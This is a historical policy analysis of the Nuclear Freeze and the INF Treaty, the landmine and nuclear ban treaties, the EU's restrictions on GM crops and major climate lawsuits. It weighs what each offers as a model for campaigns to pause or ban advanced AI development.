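### What the campaign changed

The United States and the Soviet Union eventually agreed to disarm in part. Talks on medium-range missiles in Europe began in 1981 and on long-range weapons in 1982, but the Soviet side walked out of both in late 1983. Negotiations resumed in March 1985, the month Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader, and in December 1987 he and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. It banned all US and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991, according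 to Brookings (2016).

Wittner goes too far in arguing that both countries had stopped testing, developing and deploying nuclear weapons by the early 1990s, and that the Freeze had therefore secured its objectives. The US Navy began deploying a new submarine missile, the Trident II, in 1990 and kept adding more. Nobody ever negotiated a halt to production.

The best-documented effect was on spending. Reagan wanted 200 MX missiles and got 50, after a five-year lobbying effort that ran alongside the Freeze. In December 1982 Congress withheld money for producing the missile. Cockburn and Ridgeway (1983), in *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan*, wrote that no modern president had ever lost a vote over a major weapon before. Activists later asked Congress to cut off funds for nuclear tests, which it did in 1992. Unlike the House resolution, these limits were binding, and Congress could impose them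 without Soviet consent. The MX fight fits Forsberg's theory a little awkwardly because it was a single-weapon campaign. Her broad demand brought in people who would never have joined such a fight, but the law changed where activists asked Congress to refuse money for something specific.

Budget votes also link the movement to the arms talks. Wittner's *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* draws on interviews with Reagan's officials, who had no obvious reason to flatter protesters. McFarlane told him that to get money for weapons, "you had to have an arms control policy worthy of the name." Secretary of State George Shultz warned Reagan after the 1984 election that Congress would not fund key weapons without meaningful negotiations. In *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation*, the political scientist Jeffrey Knopf (1998) used statistics and case studies from the Cold War and found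 that antinuclear protest had done a good deal to make the United States pursue talks on long-range weapons. That is good evidence about why Washington negotiated, but it doesn't explain why the two sides reached an agreement.

A second group of historians credits Reagan. He had a horror of nuclear weapons and, according to Donaghy's *The Second Cold War*, described the US plan for nuclear war as a path to "the end of civilization as we knew it." The historian Melvyn Leffler stresses that Reagan pursued the INF Treaty although many of his advisers disliked his wish to abolish nuclear weapons, and that his sincerity reassured Gorbachev. The timing gives this view some support, since Reagan proposed the "zero option", which would remove all medium-range missiles from Europe, in November 1981, when the Freeze was still little known. However, he wrote in his memoirs that the idea "sprang out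 of the realities of nuclear politics in Western Europe," where huge crowds were demonstrating against the planned American missiles. European protesters therefore have a better claim to credit for the zero option than American ones, especially as European governments were to host the missiles and could have refused.

Reagan's convictions are also hard to separate from the pressure on him. In the autumn of 1983 he told Shultz that "if things get hotter and hotter and arms control remains an issue," perhaps he should go to Moscow and propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. He seemed to want to do this already, and to see public alarm as a reason to do it soon.

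George H. W. Bush credited military strength, saying in 1992, "We didn't listen to the nuclear freeze crowd." The best argument for his view is that a freeze in 1982 would have left hundreds of Soviet SS-20 missiles aimed at Western Europe, with no American equivalents to trade for them. NATO deployed its missiles in late 1983, and under the 1987 treaty the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States. But the Soviet Union immediately responded to the deployment by leaving the talks. Knopf (2004), in *Did Reagan Win the Cold War?*, adds that Soviet military spending never rose to match Reagan's, so the build-up cannot have bankrupted Moscow in the way its admirers suppose. He does think the build-up helped persuade Soviet leaders that history was no longer moving in their favour.

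The American missiles were in Europe from 1983, but the treaty became possible only after Gorbachev took power. His government made most of the concessions. In February 1987 it stopped insisting that any deal on medium-range missiles also cover SDI, and it later agreed to scrap a new missile, the SS-23, as documents in the National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019) show. In explaining these concessions, *Geneva to Moscow 1985-8* emphasises the cost of the arms race, which was depriving the rest of the Soviet economy of resources, while Wittner emphasises the peace movement, whose leaders Gorbachev often met.

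Notes from the Soviet leadership's private meetings in February 1987 partly settle the matter. Gorbachev told colleagues that separating the medium-range missiles would be "our response to the state of public opinion around the world." This is stronger evidence than his compliments to antiwar groups in a 1988 newspaper interview, because in the meetings he had no Western audience to please. But in the notes for 26 February, published by the National Security Archive, he also complained that the Geneva talks were reaching a dead end, and Andrei Gromyko, the former foreign minister, described separating the SS-20s as a step backwards. Soviet leaders were looking for a way out of a stalled negotiation as well as responding to public opinion.

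In *More Than a FREEZE*, Claudia Kemper concludes that it makes little sense to credit either the movement or the diplomats with the INF Treaty. The evidence for the movement's influence is strongest in Washington, where it made refusing to negotiate harder, and much weaker in Moscow. Thangam, reviewing a book that credits nuclear abolitionists with helping to end the Cold War, similarly finds that the book's evidence ranges from solid to circumstantial.

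### Did both capitals step back after the march?

AI campaigners have revived the Freeze as a model. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, a page for an October 2026 walkout, cites the million people in Central Park and adds that "Washington and Moscow stepped back from the brink."

They didn't do so for several years. Reagan had already softened his language in April 1982, two months before the march, saying on the radio that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought." In the year and a half after the march, the House rejected a freeze, Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire", NATO deployed its missiles and the Soviet negotiators left the talks. Soviet sources later reported that in the autumn of 1983 the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, feared an American first strike. Historians dispute how close the two countries came to war, but any danger of it was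 greater 17 months after the march than on the day. The INF Treaty came five and a half years after the march, under a different Soviet leader. It would be more accurate to say that the march was part of a long campaign that helped push Washington into talks, and that those talks succeeded when Moscow changed course.

Lovely's lessons about making a plain demand and reaching beyond the left are more defensible, and the results in Massachusetts towns that voted for Reagan support both. The AI campaigns already have something like Forsberg's bilateral condition in the proposal that each company pause if every other one does. But the comparison has limits. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that apply nuclear history to AI and lists the usual objections, including that AI is a general-purpose technology, is developed by private firms and is hard to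 detect. In 1982 two governments owned nearly all the world's warheads, and stopping production would not have deprived voters of a product they used at work. A freeze on AI would affect companies with customers, employees and shareholders, all of whom can lobby against it.

The Freeze also shows how a movement can fail to win its demand when a politician adopts its language. The Foreign Policy Association's *Reflections 30th Anniversary June 12 Peace Rally* argues that Reagan's embrace of disarmament left activists with less to protest about and no freeze on production. AI campaigners face a similar risk now that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI say development should slow down.

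### Two bans that the main holders never joined

A campaign can also get a treaty by bypassing the governments that object. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, which six organisations founded in 1992, first hoped for a ban through UN weapons talks. Those talks worked by consensus, so any country could block a proposal. In 1996 they produced only modest restrictions. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised a conference in Ottawa by inviting every willing government to come back and sign a complete ban before the end of 1997.

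The negotiators met in Oslo and could make decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States wanted exceptions, including one for the mines along the border between North and South Korea. The other governments refused, and the United States did not join. In December 1997, 122 governments signed a treaty against the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines. The campaign and its coordinator, Jody Williams, won that year's Nobel Peace Prize.

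The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, which began in 2007, used the same method. Its supporters shifted the argument from national security to what the weapons do to people, which Laura Reed treats as the key to this kind of campaign. After three conferences on the effects of nuclear explosions, the UN General Assembly voted to start negotiations, and in July 2017 governments adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons by 122 votes to 1. The treaty took effect in January 2021, and more than 70 states have joined, none of which has nuclear weapons.

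Proceeding without the main holders of the weapons therefore sacrificed much less in the landmine treaty than in the nuclear ban. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan all stayed outside the landmine treaty, but many of its members did own mines, and they destroyed more than 55 million. The treaty also influenced some countries that never signed it. The United States, for example, almost stopped using anti-personnel mines, although it agreed in November 2024 to send some to Ukraine. The nuclear ban has not led any country to dismantle a warhead. Its supporters hope it will make nuclear weapons shameful to own and harder to finance, but those effects would take a long time to appear.

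Five of Russia's neighbours left the landmine treaty after Russia, which is not a member, laid mines across large parts of Ukraine. They decided that they could no longer accept a restriction that Russia did not share. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. Each needed only to give six months' notice. Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because a country at war remains bound until the fighting ends. In July 2025 it instead announced that it was suspending the treaty, which the text does not provide for. Norway, which also borders Russia, chose to stay.

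Willing states could write a ban on superintelligence in the same way, perhaps quickly. The landmine treaty achieved a good deal without the great powers because ordinary members had mines to give up. Very few countries have a company that could build a frontier AI system, and the leading companies are in the United States and China. Without those two countries, an AI ban would start out much like the nuclear ban, with many members that have almost nothing to give up.

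## Genetically modified crops in Europe: limiting a technology spread across many places

Between 1996 and 2004, campaigners closed much of the European market to genetically modified crops, without a treaty and against the wishes of the US government. Most European countries grew no such crops in the 1990s, just as the countries that joined the nuclear weapons ban had no warheads to give up, but together they made up a market that American seed companies wanted.

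Scientists make genetically modified (GM) crops by altering a plant's DNA in the laboratory, often adding a gene from another species. Monsanto, an American chemical and seed company, sold a soya bean that could survive its weedkiller Roundup, so farmers could spray a whole field and kill only the weeds. Farmers worldwide planted 1.7 million hectares of GM crops in 1996 and 39.9 million in 1999, one of the fastest adoptions of any technology, according to Mohorčich (2018) in *What Can the Adoption of GM Foods Teach us*. Monsanto's chairman told shareholders it was the most "successful launch of any technology ever, including the plow", as The Nation's *The Politics of Food* reported.

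GM crops shared two features with frontier AI that made them harder to stop. Large companies expected big profits from them, and no GM crop had caused a disaster that opponents could point to, as anti-nuclear campaigners could point to Chernobyl. But shoppers gave up little by refusing GM food, because the crops gave farmers cheaper weed control without making the food any better, whereas people who refuse AI systems give up something they find useful. EU law also required official approval for each new GM variety before anyone could import or grow it, so opponents could block a variety by persuading officials not to act. AI campaigners usually need officials to act, since companies in most countries can release a new model without official approval.

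### BSE, soya and public opinion

In March 1996 the British government, which had insisted for years that beef was safe, announced that bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or "mad cow disease", had probably given people a fatal brain disease. This left many people unwilling to trust official assurances about food, although BSE had nothing to do with genetic modification. Two weeks after the announcement, the EU approved imports of Monsanto's genetically modified soya. The first shipments reached Europe that autumn, and Greenpeace activists tried to block some of the ships. Shoppers could not easily avoid modified soya, because American exporters had mixed it with ordinary soya and so many processed foods contained soya.

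Opposition to GM food grew quickly in several European countries between 1996 and 1999. In EU surveys reproduced by Mohorčich, the share of people opposed rose from 46 to 65 per cent in France, from 51 to 81 per cent in Greece and from a third to just over half in Britain. It barely changed in Austria, where it was already 69 per cent, or in the Netherlands, where it was still only 25 per cent in 1999.

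Britain's hostility was fairly new. In the summer of 1996, a purée that the company Zeneca made from GM tomatoes outsold its competitors in British shops. The cans were conspicuously labelled as GM and about 18 per cent cheaper by weight, according to The Conversation's *Whatever happened to bans on GM produce in British supermarkets*. Shoppers evidently accepted a GM food when they could see what it was and save money on it. By the time the stock ran out, public opinion had turned, and the shops did not reorder.

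Some activists attacked the crops themselves. In July 1999 the head of Greenpeace UK, Peter Melchett, and 27 others cut down a trial plot of GM maize in Norfolk, and a jury later acquitted them of criminal damage. In one count of 50 actions against British field trials, 33 were covert, which suggests that the activists cared more about making research expensive than about publicity. Field trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002. Vandalism probably explains only part of that fall, because companies also had less reason to test crops for a market that was closing.

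### How pressure on supermarkets reached Monsanto

Monsanto had little reason to listen to European protesters because it sold its soya seed to American farmers. Ann Foster, its British spokeswoman, told campaigners that "people will have Roundup Ready soya, whether they like it or not," according to The Nation. Friends of the Earth and other groups turned to a secondary target, the supermarkets, with leaflets and publicity campaigns.

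Iceland, a British frozen-food chain, banned GM ingredients from its own-brand products in March 1998. Officials told the company that it would not be able to find non-GM crops, according to Farmers Weekly's *Iceland non-GM stance anti-British* (1999). Iceland found some, but other retailers showed little interest at first, according to the company's account in GMWatch's *GM food was "foisted on consumers with no real understanding"*. Marks & Spencer and Sainsbury's announced bans a year later, in March 1999. Tesco, the largest chain, followed in late April, as did Unilever, then the world's largest food manufacturer. Nestlé and Cadbury joined them within days.

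Objections from a minority of customers were enough to make the supermarkets drop GM food. *Food giants join GM ban* (Farmers Weekly, 1999) reports that Tesco acted after one in four customers surveyed wanted GM products off the shelves. Marks & Spencer told a House of Lords inquiry that its customers had demanded the change, but when asked how many, it said a rather small percentage. Even fewer people actively wanted GM food, so a supermarket would lose hardly any shoppers by dropping it but might lose some to a rival by keeping it. Switching was also fairly cheap. The Independent reported that more than 150 of Tesco's 20,000 own-label products, around 1 per cent, contained modified soya or maize.

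The pressure on supermarkets spread back along the supply chain. Seed companies sell to farmers, farmers to grain handlers, handlers to food processors, and processors to supermarkets. At each stage, the seller needs the buyer more than the buyer needs any particular seller. Farmers Weekly's *Sainsburys eliminates GM food* (1999) reports that Sainsbury's reviewed its products with more than 1,000 suppliers when it wanted GM-free food. Those suppliers had to ask their own suppliers for different soya. Sainsbury's also formed a buying consortium with Marks & Spencer and chains in France, Belgium, Switzerland and Italy. Farmers in Iowa now had to consider whether anyone in Europe would buy their harvest, even if they had never heard of Friends of the Earth, and Monsanto could not sell seed to farmers who feared losing their customers.

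US soya exports to Europe fell from 9.8 million tonnes in 1995 to 6.8 million in 1999, according to *Tesco and Asda act to phase out meat and dairy products* by the campaign group GMWatch. The figures come from a trade directory, but they don't show how much of the fall was due to the boycott rather than competition from other soya exporters. American farmers went on planting GM soya because most soya feeds animals, and European supermarkets continued to sell meat from animals that had eaten it. The supermarket chain Iceland says separating the feed had become too expensive. The pressure worked better on crops that people eat directly. In 2004, for example, Monsanto shelved a herbicide-tolerant wheat because North American growers feared that foreign buyers would reject it.

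The campaign also affected decisions inside companies. *From Streets to Suites*, a study of German drug firms, describes how protest weakened the managers who championed biotechnology and made investing in it look riskier. Some firms then shifted money away from biotechnology projects in Germany. This was only a partial success for the protesters, since a German firm could move the same research abroad.

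### How governments stopped approving crops

Governments began resisting GM crops before supermarkets did. Austria and Luxembourg banned an EU-approved GM maize in 1997, a year before the supermarket chain Iceland acted. The EU's approval procedure gave such governments a good deal of power. A company applied in one member state, whose officials assessed the crop and passed the application to the other governments, any of which could object or ask for more data. Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth gave sympathetic officials scientific papers and introduced them to scientists who saw risks. One activist said the companies' applications were "really quite sketchy" and therefore easy to criticise.

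In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules for labelling GM food and tracing it through the supply chain. Together they had enough votes to prevent any application from getting the majority it needed. France had supported biotechnology as recently as 1997, and the other four countries did not have enough votes without it. The law still allowed the European Commission, the EU's executive, to approve a crop when governments could not agree, but it approved none for nearly five years. No one formally adopted this moratorium. InforMEA, a UN database on environmental treaties, attributes it to actions and omissions by the five governments, the Commission or both.

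The EU passed the labelling and tracing rules in 2003, and the moratorium ended in 2004 when the Commission approved Bt-11, an insect-resistant sweet maize. The governments had asked for a conditional pause, and they gave it up after the EU met their condition. The labels also helped keep GM food out of the shops, because manufacturers now had to disclose GM ingredients on the packet.

### Why American campaigners achieved less

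American groups failed despite their long experience. The movement against genetic engineering in farming began in the United States and was about thirty years old by 2006, according to *Ideas, thinkers, and social networks* by the sociologist Rachel Schurman and the political scientist William Munro (2006). Their research is the fullest comparison of the British and American movements. *Targeting capital* (Schurman and Munro, 2009) concludes that the British movement effectively closed the country's market for GM food, while the American one had a negligible impact. They attribute the difference to how each country's food industry was organised and to the culture in which companies and shoppers made their decisions.

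In Europe, a few large supermarket chains competed hard, often on the quality of their food. They sold much of it under their own names, so a scare about an ingredient damaged the supermarket's reputation as well as the manufacturer's. In the United States, food shops tended to compete on price and convenience. Power lay more with the grain handlers and processors, whose names few shoppers knew. An American campaigner who persuaded one supermarket chain would still have had trouble changing what the processors bought.

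American law also gave campaigners fewer ways to limit GM crops. The Food and Drug Administration did not require labels on GM foods, so shoppers could not easily refuse them, and no group of states could block an approval as the five European governments had. The country had not had a BSE scandal either. Some established consumer groups did little. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, known for its campaigns against unhealthy fats, did not oppose Monsanto's genetically engineered cattle hormone, according to The Nation's *Food Fight Comes to America*.

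Britain and the United States differ in too many ways for a comparison to show which difference mattered most. The exceptions within the United States help because they hold American law and culture constant. Restaurant and catering chains told farmers they worried about campaigns over GM french fries, and Monsanto's GM potato disappeared from the market. Frito-Lay, Gerber and Heinz moved away from GM ingredients in 1999 because they feared a backlash. American campaigners could win when they found a large buyer with a well-known brand to protect, as Schurman and Munro's account would predict. Kitschelt attributed the results of anti-nuclear protest to the strength and openness of governments. Schurman, in *Fighting "frankenfoods"*, argues that the structure of the industry can matter as much.

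### How long the limits lasted

The United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the moratorium at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003. Three years later a WTO panel ruled that the EU had caused "undue delay" and that the countries with national bans had broken trade rules by not carrying out proper risk assessments. ASIL's *The WTO Panel on the EC-Biotech Dispute Releases Its Final Report* explains that the panel did not decide whether GM food was safe. The EU replied that the ruling would make no practical difference because approvals had already resumed.

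The EU moratorium on GMOs largely ended for imports but hardly at all for farming. By early 2006 the EU had approved more than 30 GM products for food and animal feed, according to CORDIS's *WTO panel rules EU moratorium on GMOs was illegal*. European farmers grow only one GM crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize, on roughly 100,000 hectares, nearly all in Spain. The Commission approved a GM potato in 2010, but its maker withdrew it, and an EU court annulled the approval in 2013. Some national bans also survived the WTO ruling. In 2009 a large majority of EU governments refused to make Austria and Hungary lift theirs.

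In 2015 the EU changed the law so that national governments could ban the growing of an approved GM crop for reasons such as land use or farm policy, without showing that the crop was dangerous. Within months, 19 of the 28 member states had used this power for all or part of their territory. These opt-outs are more secure than the earlier bans, which governments had to defend on scientific grounds, but they do not cover imports.

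The EU has since exempted newer techniques from some of the controls. Gene editing can change a plant's existing genes without adding any from another species. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that gene-edited plants fell under the GM rules, which extended the campaigners' victory to a technology that barely existed in 1999. On 17 June 2026 the EU partly reversed this with a law that Verfassungsblog's *New Genomic Techniques in Food and Feed* (2026) calls the most radical change to the EU's GM rules in three decades.

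The new law divides edited plants into two categories, as the European Commission's *New Genomic Techniques (NGTs)* explains. Once officials verify that a plant's changes could have arisen naturally or through ordinary breeding, they will treat it as conventional. Plants with more complex changes remain under the GM rules, as do all plants with genes from unrelated species. Plants that tolerate herbicides or make their own insecticide cannot qualify as conventional, so the law would not exempt a product like Monsanto's soya from the GM rules. The law entered into force on 16 July 2026 but will apply only from 17 July 2028.

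Some of the old opponents are still resisting. Six governments, including Austria's, voted against the law in the Council of the EU. Slovakia and a group led by a German organic plant-breeding association have challenged it in the EU's courts, according to GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules*. Several retailers, including the large German group Rewe, asked the European Parliament to require labels on food from all gene-edited plants, but they lost. For plants in the first category, the law requires a label only on the seed. This will make it harder to repeat the supermarket campaign of 1999, because a shop cannot easily refuse an ingredient it cannot identify. England loosened its rules earlier, but in June 2026 a High Court judge found that ministers had not properly assessed the effects. A hearing on the remedy was due in November, according to Case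 (2026) in *Gene-editing regulations face High Court remedy hearing*.

Campaigners kept most of their limits on the original GM crops for more than 25 years but lost some control over the next technique. EU law had regulated plants by how they were made, and breeders found another way to make them. California's training-computation threshold for AI models has a similar weakness.

### Harrison's study of GM protests and an AI pause

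In 2023 Charlie Harrison, a researcher who had taken part in AI protests, asked whether the GM campaign showed that protest could bring about a US-led pause in AI. He spent 70 to 80 hours on the history of GM crops and ten more on research about protest movements, and surveyed six historians. He concluded that such a pause was possible but would be hard to win within about five years, mainly because AI protesters had no party in power on their side, whereas GM campaigners had Green parties in several European governments.

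Harrison also found reasons for optimism. The GM protests he studied were small, and AI protests of similar size were already attracting press coverage. Polls showed that many Americans were worried about AI. He thought a "trigger event" could turn worry into action even if it caused no harm, as the cloning of Dolly the sheep apparently did for GM food in 1997. He advised protesters to talk about injustice rather than the probability of extinction, to ally with artists who objected to AI companies' use of their work, and to leave chip factories alone.

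Harrison estimated in related work that protest had raised the probability of the European moratorium by 30 to 50 percentage points. This is a judgement, because nobody can observe how Europe would have responded to BSE and GM soya without Greenpeace. He also studied one successful campaign in depth, without comparing it to a failed one. He says he is less certain about his advice for AI protesters than about his historical account.

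Some of his comparisons are out of date. He argued that the biotechnology lobby of the 1990s was stronger than the AI lobby of 2023, and he put OpenAI's value at about $30 billion, but by October 2025 investors valued it at $500 billion. Political allies are also a little less scarce now that Sanders and Casar have introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, though neither belongs to the president's party.

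A more basic difficulty is that Europe was restricting a technology that other countries produced. Its governments gave up some cheaper farming, but American companies lost most of the sales. A US-led AI pause would require the leading producer to stop its own industry. The moratorium also did not stop GM farming elsewhere, and the area planted worldwide doubled from 39.9 million hectares in 1999 to 81 million in 2004. A European limit was still useful to people who feared eating GM food, because it kept the food off European plates. Someone who fears losing control of AI would gain much less from a local limit, because a system that escaped control in one country could harm people everywhere.

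Harrison recognised that AI campaigners might lack two of the GM campaign's advantages. Customer boycotts are unlikely to stop companies prepared to lose money for years, though AI companies depend on chipmakers, investors and insurers whom campaigners could press. Decentralised politics may also work differently. In Europe a few strict governments could hold up approvals for everyone, whereas AI companies might leave a strict US state for Texas. His study therefore supports a narrower conclusion than its optimistic passages suggest. A small movement can beat a rich industry quickly if it has access to a veto and to buyers who can easily switch, and AI campaigners do not yet have either.

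### Did the movement win with false claims?

One reader criticized Harrison for not mentioning that Europe's restrictions were a mistake. Harrison replied that perhaps he should have stated the scientific consensus that GM crops are safe. In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed hundreds of studies and found no good evidence that GM foods on the market were riskier to eat than conventional ones. Campaigners had often claimed or implied the opposite, for instance by using the word "Frankenfood".

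The best-known claim that GM food was harmful came from Arpad Pusztai, a biochemist in Aberdeen, who said on British television in August 1998 that GM potatoes had stunted the growth of rats and weakened their immune systems. The Royal Society reviewed the work in 1999 and found it too flawed to support any conclusion. By then, newspapers had already covered the story heavily for much of February, the month before Marks & Spencer and Sainsbury's announced their GM bans.

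Given the timing, this false alarm probably helped to move the British supermarkets, but it came too late to explain the national bans of 1997 or Austria's hostility in 1996. Many opponents also objected for reasons unrelated to food safety, such as patents on living things or a few companies' control of seed. Some of the environmental worries turned out to be justified. In British field trials reported in 2003, fields of GM beet and oilseed rape had fewer weeds and insects than conventional ones because the weedkiller worked so well. This left less food for birds.

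False claims about food also did harm outside Europe. In 2002 Zambia's president called GM maize "poison" and refused it as food aid during a severe shortage. Zambian officials also feared that GM maize would cost their farmers sales to Europe.

The GM campaign shows how to win a limit, but its methods don't ensure that the limit is a good one, because the pressure on supermarkets worked whether or not customers' fears were true. When Marks & Spencer announced its ban, it said it believed there was "a place for genetic modification", according to The Irish Times' *Marks & Spencer says No to GM food*. AI campaigners could copy the choice of targets without copying the scare stories. Exaggerated claims could lose them the support of AI researchers, whom lawmakers will want to hear from before they restrict anything. Many of these researchers share the campaigners' fear of losing control of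 the technology, whereas few plant scientists thought GM food was dangerous to eat.

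## Climate lawsuits: what courts have ordered governments and companies to do

A judge needs evidence that a government or company has broken the law before ordering it to change. *Global Trends in Climate Litigation* (Setzer and Higham, 2026) counts more than 3,600 climate cases in 62 countries by the end of 2025, over half of them in the United States. Many concern a single permit or advertisement. The most ambitious, which the report calls framework cases, ask a judge to make a whole government or company cut its emissions.

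Framework cases are harder to win than the Wyhl lawsuits, in which neighbours sued over one reactor, because greenhouse gases come from sources all over the world and harm people everywhere. A claim filed against AI developers in November 2026 faces similar difficulties.

### Five hurdles

To get standing, a claimant usually has to show a harm that other people don't share, but warming harms nearly everybody. A judge may therefore decide that no claimant qualifies, or worry that granting standing to one person means granting it to the whole population.

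The claimant must also show causation, which is difficult because many emitters contribute to climate damage. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer and mountain guide, sued the German energy company RWE because a glacial lake threatened to flood his home. In 2025 a German appeal court accepted that such a claim could succeed in principle, but rejected his because it found the flood risk to his house too low.

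A defendant that clearly contributes to the harm has broken the law only if there is a legal standard for its conduct. Everyone who drives a petrol car emits carbon dioxide, so the court has to know how much is too much.

Judges are also reluctant to take decisions that the separation of powers leaves to elected politicians. In March 2026 Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed claims that would have stopped BMW and Mercedes from selling new petrol and diesel cars after 2030. According to Setzer and Higham, it held that only the legislature could set carbon budgets for individual companies. The judges in the final Wyhl ruling had shown similar restraint about scientific disputes.

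Lastly, the court needs a remedy it can supervise, such as an order to cut emissions by a given percentage by a given date. An order to "stop dangerous climate change" would have no clear test of compliance. If there is an accepted number for the cut, the judge can use it as both a standard and a remedy, and she is less open to the charge of inventing policy.

### Urgenda v. Netherlands

The environmental foundation Urgenda wrote to the Dutch government in November 2012, demanding that the country cut greenhouse gas emissions to at least 25 per cent below 1990 levels by 2020. It sued a year later, according to Linklaters' *Climate Litigation*. IISD reports that it sued on behalf of 886 citizens. In court, Urgenda asked for a cut of 40 per cent, or at least 25 per cent. The government relied on an EU-wide target of 20 per cent.

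Two of the obstacles were unusually easy to overcome because Dutch law lets interest groups sue on behalf of the people they represent, and the government accepted the climate science. The two sides disagreed mainly about how fast the country had to act and whether a court could decide that.

In June 2015 the district court in The Hague ordered the Dutch government to cut emissions by at least 25 per cent. It held that Urgenda could not rely on human rights directly, because a foundation is not itself a victim, so it applied ordinary negligence law instead. One of the tests it used weighs how likely and how serious an accident is against the trouble of preventing it. That test came from a 1965 ruling about a man who fell through a cellar hatch that a delivery man had left open in an Amsterdam café.

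The appeal court upheld the order in October 2018 but based it on the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the right to life and the right to private and family life. Residents could rely on those rights, so Urgenda could do so on their behalf. Lawyers elsewhere in Europe could use this reasoning more easily than a Dutch negligence rule, because their countries had signed the same convention. The Dutch Supreme Court dismissed the government's final appeal on 20 December 2019.

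The 25 per cent figure came from a 2007 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body. In one IPCC scenario, the world had a reasonable chance of limiting warming to 2°C if developed countries cut their emissions by 25 to 40 per cent by 2020. This range was not legally binding, but the Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2019) found that governments had endorsed it at successive UN climate conferences and that EU bodies had called for 30 per cent. The Dutch government had aimed for 30 per cent until 2011. Its environment minister told parliament in 2009 that a cut of 25 to 40 per cent was necessary "to stay on a credible track", and the government later lowered the target without giving a scientific reason. The judges chose the bottom of the range to leave politicians as much discretion as possible.

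The most debatable step was applying a group target to a single country. The IPCC's range for emissions cuts covered developed countries together, and they had never agreed how to divide it. The court replied that the Netherlands, a rich country with high emissions per head, could hardly be required to cut less than the average. That inference is sensible, but it meant a court was settling a question that diplomats had left open.

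The government also argued that Dutch cuts would make no measurable difference to the climate, that other EU countries could use the emission allowances the Dutch gave up, and that companies might move abroad. The appeal judges found no proof that companies would leave. The Supreme Court added that every country could escape its duty if it could point at the others, and that "no reduction is negligible", because each tonne emitted uses up part of a limited global carbon budget. This last argument works for climate change because the harm grows with total emissions, but it would be weaker for a danger that one actor could cause alone.

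The court addressed the separation of powers, saying judges should set such a minimum only in clear-cut cases. It ordered a result and left ministers and parliament to choose the measures.

When the court ruled in 2018, forecasters expected an emissions cut of 23 per cent by 2020, with a range of 19 to 27. The actual cut was 25.5 per cent. The government had closed a coal-fired power station early and announced further measures in April 2020, but the pandemic, a mild winter and cheap gas also lowered emissions that year. Emissions rose by about 2 per cent in 2021, back above the level the court had set for 2020. International IDEA's *Urgenda Foundation v State of the Netherlands* correctly lists the order as implemented, but the government would probably have missed the target without the pandemic.

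### Rights claims in Strasbourg, Germany and the United States

KlimaSeniorinnen, a Swiss association of more than 2,000 older women, argued at the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg that heatwaves put its members at particular risk. In April 2024 the court dismissed the claims of four women who had also sued as individuals, because they had not shown that warming affected them severely enough. But it allowed the association to sue for its members, and 16 of the 17 judges found that Switzerland had violated the right to private and family life. The country had missed its own 2020 emissions target and had no carbon budget, a cap on its total future emissions. The court also relaxed the test for causation, requiring the association to show only that the missing measures would have had a real prospect of reducing the harm, not that Swiss emissions caused any particular heatwave.

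On the same day, the court dismissed a claim by six young Portuguese people against 33 countries, because the applicants had not gone through the Portuguese courts first and did not live in the other 32 countries.

In Neubauer v. Germany (2021), young Germans won with an argument about freedom. They challenged a law that required a 55 per cent cut in emissions by 2030 but specified little for the years after. Official advisers had estimated how much carbon dioxide Germany could still emit, and under the law the country would use up most of that amount by 2030. Later governments would then have to restrict travel, heating and much else very abruptly. The Federal Constitutional Court ruled that this threatened the claimants' future liberty and told parliament to set out the path beyond 2030. It rejected the more obvious argument that the government was failing to protect people from a dangerous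 climate. Germany's top courts hear many climate cases and a fairly low share succeed, so the choice of argument may have mattered a good deal.

Two American cases backed by the same organisation, Our Children's Trust, ended in opposite ways. In Juliana v. United States, 21 young people sued the federal government in 2015 to demand a national plan to phase out fossil fuel emissions. In 2020 a federal appeal court accepted that some of them had suffered real injuries and that they had enough evidence of causation to go to trial. But it dismissed the case by two votes to one because the majority believed judges had no power to order and supervise such a plan. Under US federal law, a claimant has no standing if the court cannot provide a remedy. The claimants tried to revive the case with a narrower request, but the Supreme Court declined to hear them in March 2025, ending the case after almost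 ten years without a trial.

In Held v. Montana, 16 young people sued the state under its constitution, which guarantees "a clean and healthful environment". They challenged a law that barred state agencies from considering greenhouse gases when reviewing new projects. A judge struck down the law in August 2023 after a trial, and the state's supreme court upheld the decision six to one in December 2024. The court rejected Montana's argument that its own emissions hardly mattered, saying the claimants could enforce their right against the state even if others kept polluting.

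The Montana claimants won partly because the judge had already thrown out their request for a statewide plan, which left a much smaller remedy. She needed no expertise in energy policy to strike out a few lines of a statute. The ruling required agencies to consider greenhouse gases but set no limit on emissions, so agencies could still approve a mine or power plant after considering them.

### Shell and the missing percentage

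Milieudefensie, the Dutch branch of Friends of the Earth, sued Shell, and in May 2021 the district court in The Hague ordered the company to cut emissions by 45 per cent from 2019 levels by 2030. The order covered emissions from Shell's own operations, its suppliers and the customers who burn its fuel. The judges based the percentage on estimates of the global cuts needed to limit warming to 1.5°C.

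An appeal court reversed the order in November 2024. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2024), the court recognised protection from dangerous climate change as a human right, drawing on the Urgenda judgment, and agreed that Shell had a duty to reduce its emissions. But it found too little scientific agreement on the percentage by which a single oil company should cut its emissions. A company that sells gas to replace coal, for instance, may raise its own emissions while lowering global emissions.

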